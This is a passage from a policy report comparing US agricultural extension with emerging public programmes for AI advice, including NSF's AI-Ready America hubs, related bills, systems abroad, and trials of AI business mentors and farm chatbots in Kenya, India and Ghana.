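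AccessiBe settled an FTC case for $1 million in 2025. The company had said its AI tool could make any website meet the accepted standards for disabled users, and the FTC found that it could not. The company had also presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions, so a business owner who researched the tool before buying it could have been reading accessiBe's advertising.

These cases can't show how common such claims are, because the FTC pursues only a few sellers. It also acts after people have bought the product and, like the Nebraska tractor tests, does best against measurable claims. Most losses, such as an unused subscription or a month spent setting up the wrong tool, are probably too small to reach a regulator. Enforcement can also leave the buyer with the original problem. Disabled customers have sued many businesses whose websites had accessibility tools installed, and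 a shop that relied on accessiBe's promise would still have had to fix its site.

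## What have governments set up to give advice on AI?

The FTC can punish a seller after a business has bought a bad tool, but it doesn't help anybody choose a good one. The US programme closest to extension for that purpose is TechAccess: AI-Ready America, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in March 2026. NSF plans to pay one organisation in each state and territory, called a Coordination Hub, to coordinate the bodies that already advise people there. Three other agencies are partners. USDA will connect the hubs to Cooperative Extension, the Small Business Administration (SBA) to its counselling centres, and the Department of Labor to its job centres and apprenticeships.

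### What a hub would do

NSF's call for proposals, *TechAccess* (2026), offers up to 56 hubs $1 million a year each for three years. A hub that shows a compelling need can get a fourth year of money while it closes down or moves to other funding. Funding all 56 hubs would cost $168 million to $224 million, depending on how many get a fourth year. Wyoming's hub would get as much as California's, whereas Smith-Lever money for agricultural extension depends mostly on rural and farm population.

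NSF gives each hub five jobs:

1. Keep a public inventory of the state's AI training, equipment and support services.
2. Write a state plan for AI readiness with local partners, and collect data to check progress.
3. Give small businesses, local governments and others hands-on help with AI, from advice to installation.
4. Coordinate training across schools, colleges and job programmes, without delivering it directly.
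5. Bring together employers, colleges and agencies in the state's main industries, such as energy or farming.

The hands-on help is the closest to a county agent's work, but a hub does not have to provide it with its own staff. NSF tells hubs to work through Cooperative Extension, Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs), job centres and similar bodies "wherever possible", and to find more help where those fall short. NSF strongly encourages using these bodies but does not make it a condition of funding, so a state could leave Extension out. However, applicants have to explain their choice of partners, and reviewers might well ask about the omission.

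A florist in Topeka who wants to know whether an AI ordering tool is worth paying for would probably never deal with the hub. The florist would call the nearest SBDC, where a counsellor might have taken a course that the hub had found, and could pass a hard question to a specialist on the hub's list. NSF lets hubs build such a list, which it calls an AI Deployment Corps, from people with recognised credentials. If the SBDC had nobody free, the hub would be responsible for noticing and finding somebody else.

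NSF wants each hub to be a "neutral convening entity" but doesn't define neutral. From the context, it seems to mean neutral among the schools, employers and agencies that the hub brings together, which often compete for the same grants. NSF sets no rule in the call about independence from AI vendors. Even a for-profit business may be eligible to run a hub, according to SIGNAL Media's *NSF Prepares To Announce Artificial Intelligence Coordination Hubs*.

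NSF also requires applicants to explain how their hubs would attract support from industry, philanthropy, state agencies or elsewhere, and reviewers judge whether the plan is credible. But NSF forbids applicants to pledge matching funds in their budgets, whereas the Smith-Lever match gives states and counties a lasting stake in extension. A hub with three years of funding and no guaranteed partner would have good reason to accept whatever an AI company offered.

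Each hub must report how many people it trained, how many businesses and public bodies it helped, and how many hours or dollars they saved through AI. Savings are a better measure than visits, but a hub would probably have to ask its clients for the figure, as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership does. None of NSF's measures gives a hub credit for persuading a business not to buy an AI tool. But NSF defines AI literacy as starting with "Why AI?" and "When AI?", so an adviser would have grounds for sometimes answering "not yet". NSF's list is only a minimum, so a hub could also add its own measure, such as the number of clients who tried a tool and dropped it.

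### The national lead

One organisation, the National Coordination Lead, would support all the hubs. NSF's *Webinar for AI-Ready America National Coordination Lead* (2026) puts the award at $5 million a year for five years, though NSF's programme page gave a ceiling of $3 million. The lead would find out what the hubs need, build a shared library of materials, hold a yearly meeting and run competitions for pilot projects. NSF expects to spend $5 million to $10 million on each competition. The lead would not run programmes in the states itself.

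NSF will pay the lead in fixed amounts as it reaches agreed milestones, so that its work is "outcomes driven, not just activity driven". But the milestones NSF suggests are mostly activities. For example, the lead would assess the needs of the first hubs in the first three months and hold its first annual meeting within a year. Meeting these milestones would not show whether any florist had received good advice, though NSF and the lead can still negotiate better ones.

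The lead must also persuade companies and foundations to contribute resources, expertise, direct help and internships, and should do so as a "trusted, neutral coordinator". Those two duties could conflict. A company that paid part of a counsellor's salary and asked for nothing in return would do little harm, but one that gave every SBDC free licences for its own assistant would do more, because counsellors would learn that product best and find it easiest to recommend.

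Applicants have to include a section on conflicts of interest. NSF said in the webinar that the lead may not run or join a hub, or compete for pilot money, because it would then be helping to oversee a programme that paid it twice. NSF mentioned no similar bar on ties to AI vendors. It could still add one, because it is using a flexible contract called an "other transaction", whose terms are negotiated for each award.

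NSF planned to choose the lead by September 2026. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate running the programme, told SIGNAL Media that the agency hoped to name "maybe a dozen or so" hubs in the autumn. By early December, NSF did not appear to have announced the lead or any hubs. Applicants for the next 20 hubs must send letters of intent by 15 December and full proposals by 15 January 2027. The remaining states and territories have until July 2027 to apply, which means many of them could not have a hub before late 2027.

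### The workshop behind the programme

NSF published its call less than eight weeks after a workshop that it had helped to pay for. SeedAI, a Washington non-profit that works on AI policy and training, held the workshop for about 100 people on 29 and 30 January 2026, with further money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America* lists the participants, who included federal officials, academics, education groups, trade associations, and staff from Google, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, Scale AI and Accenture. The Wisconsin and Montana Extension services sent people, as did the Extension Foundation, a non-profit that supports the state services. One participant came from an SBDC. The list identifies nobody as a farmer or shop owner, although the National Small Business Association sent two people.

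Ten of the eleven people NSF later listed as the programme's team attended the workshop, so it is hard to tell how much the workshop shaped the programme and how much the programme's planners shaped the workshop.

The participants' main conclusion was that the United States doesn't need a new network to spread AI. The Small Business Development Center network alone has over 1,000 centres in 63 state and territorial systems. But both it and Extension lack the staff, training and equipment to take on AI as well. Participants thought money would go furthest if spent on training advisers, because each adviser's training benefits every owner they later counsel. They also preferred to start with a local problem rather than the technology. In one of their examples, New Mexico State University's AI institute worked with cattle farmers, learned that they needed to track animals by location, and only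 then brought up AI.

SeedAI based its findings on transcripts of the talks and table discussions and on an optional follow-up survey of participants. Its staff looked for recurring themes, and some participants and outside experts reviewed the draft. This is a sensible way to learn what about 100 informed people think, but it can't support the claim that projects which begin with a problem "consistently outperform" the others, because nobody compared the two kinds. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not who said it, so readers can't tell whether a point came from a county agent or a software company. Many participants also worked for the kinds of organisation they wanted the government to fund.

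Participants most often said people adopt AI because of their peers' example, which fits what Ryan and Gross heard from Iowa corn farmers and the results of the village trials in Malawi. They also said farmers trust extension agents because the agents have no commercial ties. This explanation has less support, since no survey has isolated that cause and many agents had close ties to the Farm Bureau until the 1950s.

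The participants' accounts of vendors are probably the most useful part of the workshop for anyone designing a hub. Participants described technology companies that offered institutions equipment or tools on condition that the institutions did not work with competitors. They also warned that people trained on one product may be unable to use another, and that the product may be gone in two years. These accounts show that such offers happen, but not how often. SeedAI recommended that partnerships with industry include safeguards against dependence on a vendor. NSF's call, published afterwards, contains none. SeedAI's examples of good practice include a training scheme run by Amazon Web Services, which had a representative at the workshop.

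NSF also departed from the participants' first recommendation, which was many years of funding for permanent staff in the existing networks, modelled on Smith-Lever. The participants also asked for regional coordination, but warned that it "cannot run on grant cycles alone". NSF chose to fund coordination instead, through grants that end after three or four years. However, NSF is a grant-making agency, and only Congress could set up a permanent formula grant for AI advice.

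### Are the advisers ready?

A hub that relies on Extension needs agents who know something about AI. SeedAI reports that agents, like community college teachers and workforce trainers, mostly teach themselves about AI, with no recognised credential in the subject. This claim comes from the impressions of people at a workshop, not a survey of agents, but it is plausible. Universities train agents in crops, nutrition or youth work, and an agent who takes a week to learn about AI has to cancel a week of farm visits or meetings.

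Many of the people they advise are learning faster. Participants described mechanics who used ChatGPT instead of repair manuals before their managers knew. A beginners' lesson would be of little use to those mechanics. An adviser would help more by asking which answers had turned out to be wrong and what the mechanics now check.

The Extension Foundation has built a chatbot, ExtensionBot, on more than 360,000 selected extension publications. It could save an agent time on a question about nematodes, but it would be less help when a client asks which AI bookkeeping product to buy, because extension has written about crops for a century and has hardly begun to test software.

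*MSU Extension preps 'AI to Answers' launch* (Gregory, 2026) describes an Extension project in Mississippi whose workshops teach people in farm and rural businesses, and Extension staff, to use AI for marketing. James Barnes, an economist at Mississippi State University Extension, leads the project with Alabama A&M, one of the historically Black land-grant universities. It is funded from a $1 million USDA grant that the Extension Foundation divides among several projects.

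"Nobody we serve has time to become an AI expert," Barnes said. He expects a farm that takes in tourists to be able to draft a season's marketing in an afternoon. Drafting adverts, like drafting letters, is easy to try out, so it is a good place for an adviser to start. The project builds on a marketing course that the same service has run since 2012, with coaching for individual owners, so it already has clients who know the staff.

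Participants will learn to use Claude and ChatGPT. Teaching two rival products is better than teaching one, and a workshop on AI in general would be too vague to be useful. But the project does not compare AI products the way a variety trial compares seeds, so a farmer who finishes the course may not know whether a third assistant would be cheaper or better. In September 2026 the organisers were still scheduling the workshops, so there are no results yet.

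Other federal programs reach more people with less personal contact. The Labor Department offers every worker a free course by text message that takes ten minutes a day for a week, according to SIGNAL Media. It covers what AI is, what people use it for and how to check its answers. Because the course is meant for every American worker, it can't include much advice for any one job, unlike the texts that advised African farmers to buy lime.

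The SBA's Small Business Digital Alliance is a partnership with national technology companies. SeedAI rightly praises it because its counsellors start from an owner's problems rather than a particular product. But the partners sell technology to small firms, so it would be worth checking how often the counsellors recommend something that none of the partners sells.

Some states have set up their own programs without waiting for NSF. Massachusetts has an AI Hub that gives researchers computing power and shared data, supports start-ups, and helps small businesses adopt AI. Pennsylvania has concentrated on its own civil servants, training them and creating a board to govern the use of generative AI. New Jersey started a $20 million fund with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, but the fund supports start-ups and does not provide advice to small businesses. A national lead would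 have to coordinate states with very different ideas of AI readiness.

### Bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the AI for Main Street Act by 395 votes to 14 in January 2026. The bill would make help with AI part of the job of Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs). The House vote only sent the bill to the Senate, though some websites call it a law. If it does not pass both houses before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

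The centres can advise on AI without the Act. Colorado's SBDC network already does, and SeedAI lists it as a model for others. The Act would matter more in states where the centres have done nothing on AI. It would also make AI a more lasting part of their work than an NSF grant could, because the duty would remain after the hubs' money ran out. But the duty alone wouldn't fund more counsellors, and the time existing counsellors spent on AI would leave them less for business plans and loan applications.

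A separate Senate bill from Maria Cantwell and Jerry Moran would have the Commerce Department work with the SBA to produce AI training materials for small businesses. Good materials would save each centre from writing its own, but they would go out of date quickly, so somebody would need to keep revising them.

The FARM AI Act would add AI to the Smith-Lever Act. States already read the Smith-Lever Act broadly enough for Mississippi to teach marketing with chatbots, but naming AI would settle any doubt about whether agents may spend federal money on AI advice. It would also connect that advice to the Smith-Lever formula grant, the kind of money that participants in SeedAI's workshop wanted.

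The grant isn't growing, so if Congress adds a subject, each county has to decide what to teach less of. A county with many small firms and few farms might gladly accept that, but a grower with diseased soybeans would not.

### Systems abroad

The European Union's network is older than the American one and closer to extension in one respect. Since 2022 the EU has helped fund about 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, usually paying half the cost while national governments and other partners pay the rest. Each hub is typically a group of universities, research centres and business associations in one region. The hubs help small firms and public bodies with digital technology in general, and in October 2025 the European Commission announced it would turn them into "Experience Centres for AI".

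Their most distinctive service is called "test before invest". For example, a factory with 30 workers might be thinking of buying a camera system that spots cracked parts. It can take a box of good and cracked parts to the hub, run them through a similar system and count the cracks the system misses. This is much like a demonstration on a local farm, and NSF doesn't list anything like it among the duties of its hubs. However, the result applies to one factory's parts, and other factories learn from it only if the hub publishes it.

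The hubs ask clients to fill in a questionnaire about their use of technology before and after receiving help. A higher score afterwards means that a firm reports using more technology. The firm may not be making more money, and it might have bought the technology without the hub's help.

Britain provides AI advice for firms separately from training for the public. In 2023 its innovation agency, Innovate UK, started BridgeAI, a £100 million programme for industries that were slow to adopt AI, including farming, construction and transport. Much of the money went to project grants, but the programme also gave firms access to independent scientific advisers through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI research. Few small firms could otherwise afford advice from researchers with no product to sell. However, these researchers may know very little about the industries they advise,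 such as construction.

The British government relies much more on vendors to teach the public about AI. In June 2025 it agreed with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030, and in January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million. The companies supply many of the courses, which costs the government little, but a worker's first lesson in when to use AI may come from a company that benefits from frequent use.

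Singapore's government goes furthest in choosing products for firms. Its media and technology regulator approves a list of digital tools for small firms, and a grant covers up to half the price of anything on it. Owners can also get free advice at SME Centres, which chambers of commerce and trade associations run with public money. In 2024 the government added a trial in which small firms could use generative AI tools for marketing and customer service for three months before committing to them.

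An approved list would have helped the American health IT advisers, who had far too many products to learn. But vendors have a lot to gain from getting on such a list, and it works only if the people who keep it test products properly and remove bad ones quickly. An adviser working from a government list may also find it awkward to tell an owner that nothing on it is worth buying, even at half price.

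According to official figures, the share of small and medium-sized firms in Singapore using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. The subsidies and advisers may have contributed, but free chatbots also became popular in those years, and firms in countries without such a programme adopted them too.

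## Does advice on AI help the people who receive it?

Singapore's figures measure how many firms use AI, but not whether advice made them better off. Few researchers have compared people who received such advice with similar people who did not. "Advice on AI" can also mean either a person teaching a business owner to use AI or an AI system answering the owner's questions about prices, staff or pests. Good results from one would not show that the other works.

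### Teaching firms to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 startups that hoped to grow fast. Every startup got access to AI models, credits to spend on them and technical training. The researchers randomly assigned about half to extra lessons, which, according to Buteau's online summary, were a weekly hour of case studies on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. One of those companies had automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers. The remaining startups spent the hour on general topics, such as working out who their customers were.

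Over ten weeks, the startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups, or roughly nine compared with six. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, earned 1.9 times as much revenue, and wanted 39.5% less money from investors. Both groups had the same tools and technical lessons, so the gains came from seeing where a company might use AI. British firms reported a similar problem to DSIT, with far more naming the lack of a use for AI as an obstacle than naming the cost.

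Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical one probably gained much less than the reported figure. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks by automating how it priced bids. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the beginning, and some of the data came from the founders' own reports. The founders had also joined a programme about AI and could rebuild their companies in a week, unlike a garage with three mechanics and a full diary.

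Vendors also contributed to the trial, with Google Cloud, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Manus giving each startup credits and tools worth about $25,000. Both groups received this support, so it can't explain the difference in results. But the case studies Buteau lists are all success stories, and nobody tested lessons that included companies that had tried AI and dropped it.

A British programme had a more neutral adviser, but the evidence on it is weaker. In *AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes*, Drydakis (2025) studied a free four-month course that a university ran for 121 small-business owners who were non-native, disabled or not heterosexual. A year after the first survey, the owners used more AI tools and used them more often. Those with stronger digital skills tended to report faster revenue growth, and this link was stronger after the course. But the study had no comparison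 group, and it ran from 2023 to 2024, when millions of people were taking up chatbots without any course.

Owners also need to notice when AI is wrong, because a business plan with a made-up product could lose somebody a loan. Zhao, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen*, had owners check AI-written plans together at workshops in Maryland. Their software links each claim in a plan to what the owner originally typed, and the owners check the claims alone, then in pairs, then as a group. Fourteen people took part, too few to show whether they caught more errors than they would have alone. The exercise is inexpensive, though, and a Small Business Development Center could adopt it right away.

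A British trial registered by Aristidou et al. (2025) in *AI Adoption* should teach us more about ordinary small firms. They planned to put 300 to 400 firms through a half-day workshop in December 2025. About 50 would then get a year's free use of an AI tool, about 50 would get the tool and nine months of free consulting, and about 200 would get nothing more. Since every firm attends the workshop, the researchers can't tell whether the workshop itself helps. They can compare the tool alone with the tool plus a human adviser, but with 50 firms in each group they could detect only a large difference. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describing what appears to be the same trial, says the firms had expressed interest in AI, so the results won't cover owners who think it irrelevant.

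Other researchers have registered trials of AI training. Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, planned to test a short online course in Chile. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (2025) describes a trial of a course called AI Klub. Neither trial appears to have published results yet.

### An AI mentor in Kenya

The best-known test of AI as the adviser is already three years old. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook adverts. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI mentor questions on WhatsApp. The mentor ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and the researchers gave it instructions about small Kenyan firms. For example, it would suggest raising money from family or a savings group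 instead of venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions and offered more detail on any of them.

The other half got a standard business guide. People seldom read such guides, so this group was close to one that got no advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

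The researchers combined revenue and profit into one index and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much firms differ from one another. The table shows the results from the 2024 version of the paper. The range covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Owners | Estimated effect | 95% range | Rough change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | None detectable |
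| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | About 15% higher |

The Kenyan result rules out an average gain as large as the roughly 0.5 found in earlier experiments, in which workers used AI for defined tasks such as writing. The researchers had decided to compare weaker and stronger firms before they saw the data, which makes the difference between them more believable. The harm to weaker firms is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the range for the stronger half includes zero.

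In 2024 the researchers thought the split arose because weaker owners had asked about harder problems. In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they report that both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different suggestions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, weaker owners more often cut prices, offered discounts or paid for advertising. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business. One used the mentor to plan backup power for blackouts, and a cybercafe owner began selling gaming accessories.

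Suppose a kiosk buys a drink for 40 shillings and sells it for 50. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each bottle from 10 shillings to 5, so the kiosk has to sell twice as many bottles to earn the same profit. Advice to offer a discount is reasonable for some shops, but it would hurt this one. The owner needs an adviser who will check the margin and explain this.

The trial doesn't show whether a human adviser would have done better, because no group had one, and poor business counsellors also give generic advice such as telling people to advertise. The owners were also unusual. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. GPT-4 is weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably give better advice. Its designers could also make it ask about margins before suggesting a price cut. But owners would still have to choose among its suggestions, which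 is where the weaker owners went wrong.

There is little newer evidence on AI as a business adviser. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a trial by Google and NFTE, a non-profit that teaches entrepreneurship. Students who practised with Google's AI tool, Vantage, scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who did not. The trial had only 52 students, 16 of them in the comparison group, and the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Google also had a stake in the result, and a better business plan may not lead to a better business.

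Several larger trials are under way. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes one with 600 firms, and Innovations for Poverty Action is testing a training programme and a chatbot they can use by voice with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. J-PAL's *AI for social good* still lists how best to raise small firms' profits with AI among its open questions.

An AI adviser can also be biased without having anything to sell. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot changed what they knew and what they asked of their doctors. The researchers attribute the direction of the changes to "defensive guardrails" from the chatbot's training, and note that its developer's aims need not match the health system's. Californian pest advisers who worked for a single farm may have had a similar problem,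 as they seemed to recommend extra spraying to avoid blame.

### How a farm chatbot answers a question

Farm chatbots work in a more controlled way than the Kenyan mentor did, because they draw their answers from documents that somebody has approved. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation paid for them through a programme called AIEP, the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform. Suppose a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones one of the services because the rains are late and she wants to know when to plant her beans:

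1. One model turns her spoken Swahili into text, and another translates the text into English.
2. The system works out that the question is about beans and depends on the weather, so it requests a forecast.
3. It searches its library for passages on when to plant beans in Kenya.
4. A language model writes an answer from those passages and the forecast.
5. Other models translate the answer into Swahili and read it aloud, five to eight seconds after she asked.

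Engineers call steps 3 and 4 retrieval-augmented generation. An extension service can decide what goes into the library and replace a bulletin when it goes out of date, which it can't do with what a general chatbot learned in training. But the search may fetch the wrong passage, or the model may add something that no passage contains. Errors can also occur before the search. One service misheard the Hindi word for "mushroom" as the word for "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong thing.

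Building the library takes a lot of work. Most teams gathered dozens of sources, some more than a hundred, and qualified staff had to read them to remove advice that was wrong or didn't apply locally. Without local material, the answers tend to be bland. Koo's *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* describes an early test in which ChatGPT advised Nigerian cassava growers on weeds. Its answers weren't inaccurate, but they ignored the crop's stage of growth or recommended products farmers might not be able to afford.

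Some questions should go to a person, and Pezego, a system for advising on crop pests in Ghana, does the most to involve one. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up which pesticides are registered for the crop, drafts advice, checks the draft against the rules on dose and growth stage, and sends it to a local extension officer before the farmer sees it. The system also stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest and growth stage match.

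The officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions. They accepted 116 and made substantive corrections to the other 19, or about one in seven. Most of these corrections named a locally sold product or gave an exact dose, details where a mistake could poison someone or waste a season's money.

In a separate test on 1,240 invented cases, the full system followed all the pesticide rules 94% of the time, compared with 62% for a basic language model alone. Another AI model graded the answers. The researchers had first checked this grader against the officers' decisions, and it flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that needed correcting. The full system gave much less unsafe advice, but breaking rules in 6% of cases is still a lot if no officer reads the drafts. The researchers asked farmers whether they thought they had saved crops, but did not weigh any harvests.

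### What the farm chatbots have achieved

Farmer.Chat, one of the five AIEP services, has the most evidence behind it. Digital Green, a non-profit, built it. For the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the survey firm 60 Decibels phoned 450 Kenyans who had used the service at least once that year. About 70% said they had applied its advice in the past month, and 96% said their farming had improved. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*, about its work with OpenAI, cites the 70% figure as a sign that the approach works.

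The firm also ran a stricter check. Interviewers, who knew each farmer's last question to the chatbot but not its reply, asked what the farmer had done next. Analysts then compared the farmer's account with the chatbot's advice. Two thirds of the farmers had acted, but only 49% of the actions matched the advice even partly, which suggests that only about a third of users had done something the chatbot recommended. That is a respectable share for a free app, but less than half the headline figure.

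The survey left out people who never opened the app or couldn't use it. Just over half of those interviewed had been to university or a polytechnic, and 28% were women. Nearly half of users had first heard of Farmer.Chat from its staff, a training session, a demonstration or an extension agent. Women were more than twice as likely as men to have heard of it at a training session, and they were also more satisfied with the app. The Rockefeller Foundation describes local extension workers in India as a natural way to introduce the app, because many come from the same communities as the farmers.

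A survey of more than 800 farmers gave the five AIEP services an average satisfaction score of about 60, compared with an average of 26 for other digital farm services in Kenya. The score is the share of farmers who would strongly recommend a service minus the share who would not. But a third of farmers found some of the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to. Half of those who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the supplies. Collis and colleagues, who include staff of the programme and its funder, say the partners are only now preparing to measure yields and incomes.

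Less is known about ExtensionBot, the American chatbot built on extension publications. It gives references and directs people to their local office for more help. Extension Foundation's *ExtensionBot* reports over 60,000 conversations in the year to April 2025 on a budget of at most $180,000 a year, or no more than $3 per conversation. The total averages about 18 conversations a year in each of the system's 3,300 areas, so most agents would hardly notice them.

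The foundation gives no figures for how often the answers are right or what people did with them. It says an agricultural science council found the bot more reliable than general tools such as ChatGPT. The foundation has also helped start a group that will test farm AI for accuracy. Another partner in that group is Bayer Crop Science, which sells seed and pesticides. The safeguards used in the Nebraska tractor tests would suit this group too.

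Some reported gains are much larger. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits a tool called Virtual Agronomist with profits up to 4.7 times higher and yields 1.6 times higher, but it doesn't explain what the comparison was, and "up to" describes only the farmers with the best results. An article by Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo about a rice chatbot in India reports yield gains of 17 to 19%, but those gains came from farmers who followed a set of fertiliser recommendations, not from a test of the chatbot.

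A chatbot may be easier to keep using than other software. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a small project with farmers who had moisture sensors in their fields. For 15 days they could see the readings on a dashboard, and most had stopped looking by the second week. For the next 15 days a WhatsApp chatbot told them what the readings meant and when to water, and they used it nearly every day. Fifteen days is too short to know whether they would have kept using it.

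Rigorous results on farming should come in 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes an ongoing randomised trial of the Farmer.Chat app in 600 Kenyan villages. Some villages get help installing the app, some see a short video of a local farmer meant to raise viewers' ambitions, some get both, and the rest get neither. The researchers will measure what farmers know and adopt, and their yields and incomes. The trial is due to end in March 2027.

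### Who still needs a person?

For many farmers, the alternative to a chatbot is no adviser. The World Bank puts the usual ratio at one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, and the cost of AI advice at about $1.50 per farmer a year. At that price, a chatbot that is right most of the time could be worth having even if a good agent would be much better.

The people who gain least from AI advice may be those who most need help. The Kenyan owners who lost money already had weaker businesses, and the farmers who struggled to understand the AIEP services had less schooling. High, Singh and Nemes (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension* that Farmer.Chat still tends towards one-way communication with individuals and needs trusted local groups around it. County agents might therefore do the most good by leaving routine questions to the chatbot and spending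 more time on struggling clients and on decisions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as which pesticide to spray. This would reverse the old habit of visiting the most progressive farmers first.

That is a reasonable guess from a few studies, mostly of young or well-educated people in two countries. None of the completed trials compared an AI adviser with a human one. The British trial will come close by comparing firms that have an AI tool with firms that also have a consultant. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya in which farmers get both AI advice and services from local entrepreneurs. A full trial will follow, adding a group that gets AI advice alone. One of the partners helping to run and measure the pilot belongs to OCP, a fertiliser company. The British trial ends in December 2027, five months after the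 last deadline for states to apply for an NSF hub, so every state will have to decide how to divide the work between advisers and chatbots before the results are available.

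## Which features of extension would suit AI, and which would not?

A state applying for an AI hub can still ask why each part of extension worked on farms and whether the same reason holds for AI.

| Feature | Why it worked in farming | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff | The agent stayed for years, knew the soil and met clients again after the harvest | Partly: seeing the client's work still helps, but small firms in one county differ more than its farms |
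| Demonstrations | Neighbours had the same soil and weather and could look over the fence | Partly: most tools are cheap to try, but errors are hard to see and neighbours may be competitors |
| Public testing | Stations grew varieties side by side, and the results stayed useful for years | Yes, if testers repeat the tests often |
| Feedback to research | Agents reported problems to researchers who could work on them | Weakly: vendors do most of the research |
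| Rules on endorsement | Agents could show a table of yields and leave the choice to the farmer | Not until somebody publishes similar tables |
| Lasting shared funding | No single government could easily end the service | Yes, but NSF's hubs get three or four years of federal money |

### Local advisers and demonstrations

Extension's use of local staff is worth copying because business owners who ask for help with AI don't always know what is slowing them down. A plumber may want a tool that writes quotes faster, but an adviser who visits the office may find that quotes go out late because the prices are in a notebook in the van. An adviser on a national helpline would probably miss that.

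The county network can also take on a new subject quickly. SeedAI reports that during the Covid pandemic, a federal programme sent nearly $10 million through 72 land-grant universities for vaccine outreach and reached 20 million people. But that programme gave nearly everybody the same recommendation, while the right advice about an AI tool may differ even between neighbouring shops.

Frazier hopes AI Extension would send young Americans into rural communities. That might benefit the young Americans, but Seaman Knapp mostly hired farmers. A retired bookkeeper who has learned to test software may persuade more owners than a recent computer science graduate.

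One soybean specialist can serve a whole state because thousands of its farms grow soybeans in similar ways. Small firms have less in common. SeedAI gives the example of a family pharmacy, whose concerns look nothing like those of a small engineering firm, but both send invoices, answer enquiries and hire people. A state could appoint specialists by task, such as invoicing or bookings, and add a few for trades with unusual rules, such as pharmacy.

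Demonstrations are harder to transfer. Walter Porter lost nothing when a neighbour copied his way of growing cotton, because one more good crop did not change the price he got. Two hairdressers on one street compete for the same customers, so the one with a good booking tool has a reason to keep quiet about it. An adviser could introduce owners in the same trade from towns too far apart to compete. The demonstration would also have to include a count of the AI's errors, because a well-written letter with the wrong price looks much like one with the right price.

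Farmers needed a salesman or an extension agent to tell them about hybrid corn, but many people start using AI without any help. Martin (2026) reports in *Farmers Explore AI but Trust Takes Time* that farmers prefer general tools such as ChatGPT to products made for agriculture. An adviser will often arrive after a business's staff have started using AI, and should begin by asking which tools they use, what customer information they paste into them and who checks the answers. Owners need the most help with decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as signing a two-year contract or letting a tool talk to customers unsupervised.

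### Who could act as the experiment station?

A county agent who is not allowed to endorse a brand can give farmers a table of yields instead. An AI service with strict rules on endorsement and no test results would have the same problem as the health IT advisers, who could not tell doctors which certified products were good.

Variety trials could be adapted to AI products because software is much quicker to test than seed. A variety trial takes a season to run and stays useful for years, while an AI product may change within months, sometimes without a new name or price. Collecting a few hundred realistic tasks with known right answers would be slow, but a tester could then run each new version through them in an afternoon. The tasks would stay useful much longer than any one result. Testers would have to keep them private, because a vendor with a copy could tune its product to the test.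 They would also have to print the date and version beside every score.

Three kinds of organisation could do this work:

- **University laboratories** are the closest match. They have technical staff and a public duty, and land-grant universities already have extension offices to carry the results. But academic careers reward new findings, and nobody wins a prize for testing the same invoice reader for the sixth time. Variety trials solved this with permanent staff whose job is to run them.
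- **Standards bodies**, chiefly NIST in the United States, are good at defining how to measure something. NIST already runs a test of this kind for face recognition. Developers submit their software, NIST runs it on images that they have not seen, and it publishes the error rates under each developer's name. A simple pass mark would be less useful, as the health IT certificates showed.
- **Independent evaluators** work quickly and know the newest models. Most of them compare models on exam questions or programming, which won't help a dentist choose a product that reads patient forms, and some depend on AI companies for money or early access.

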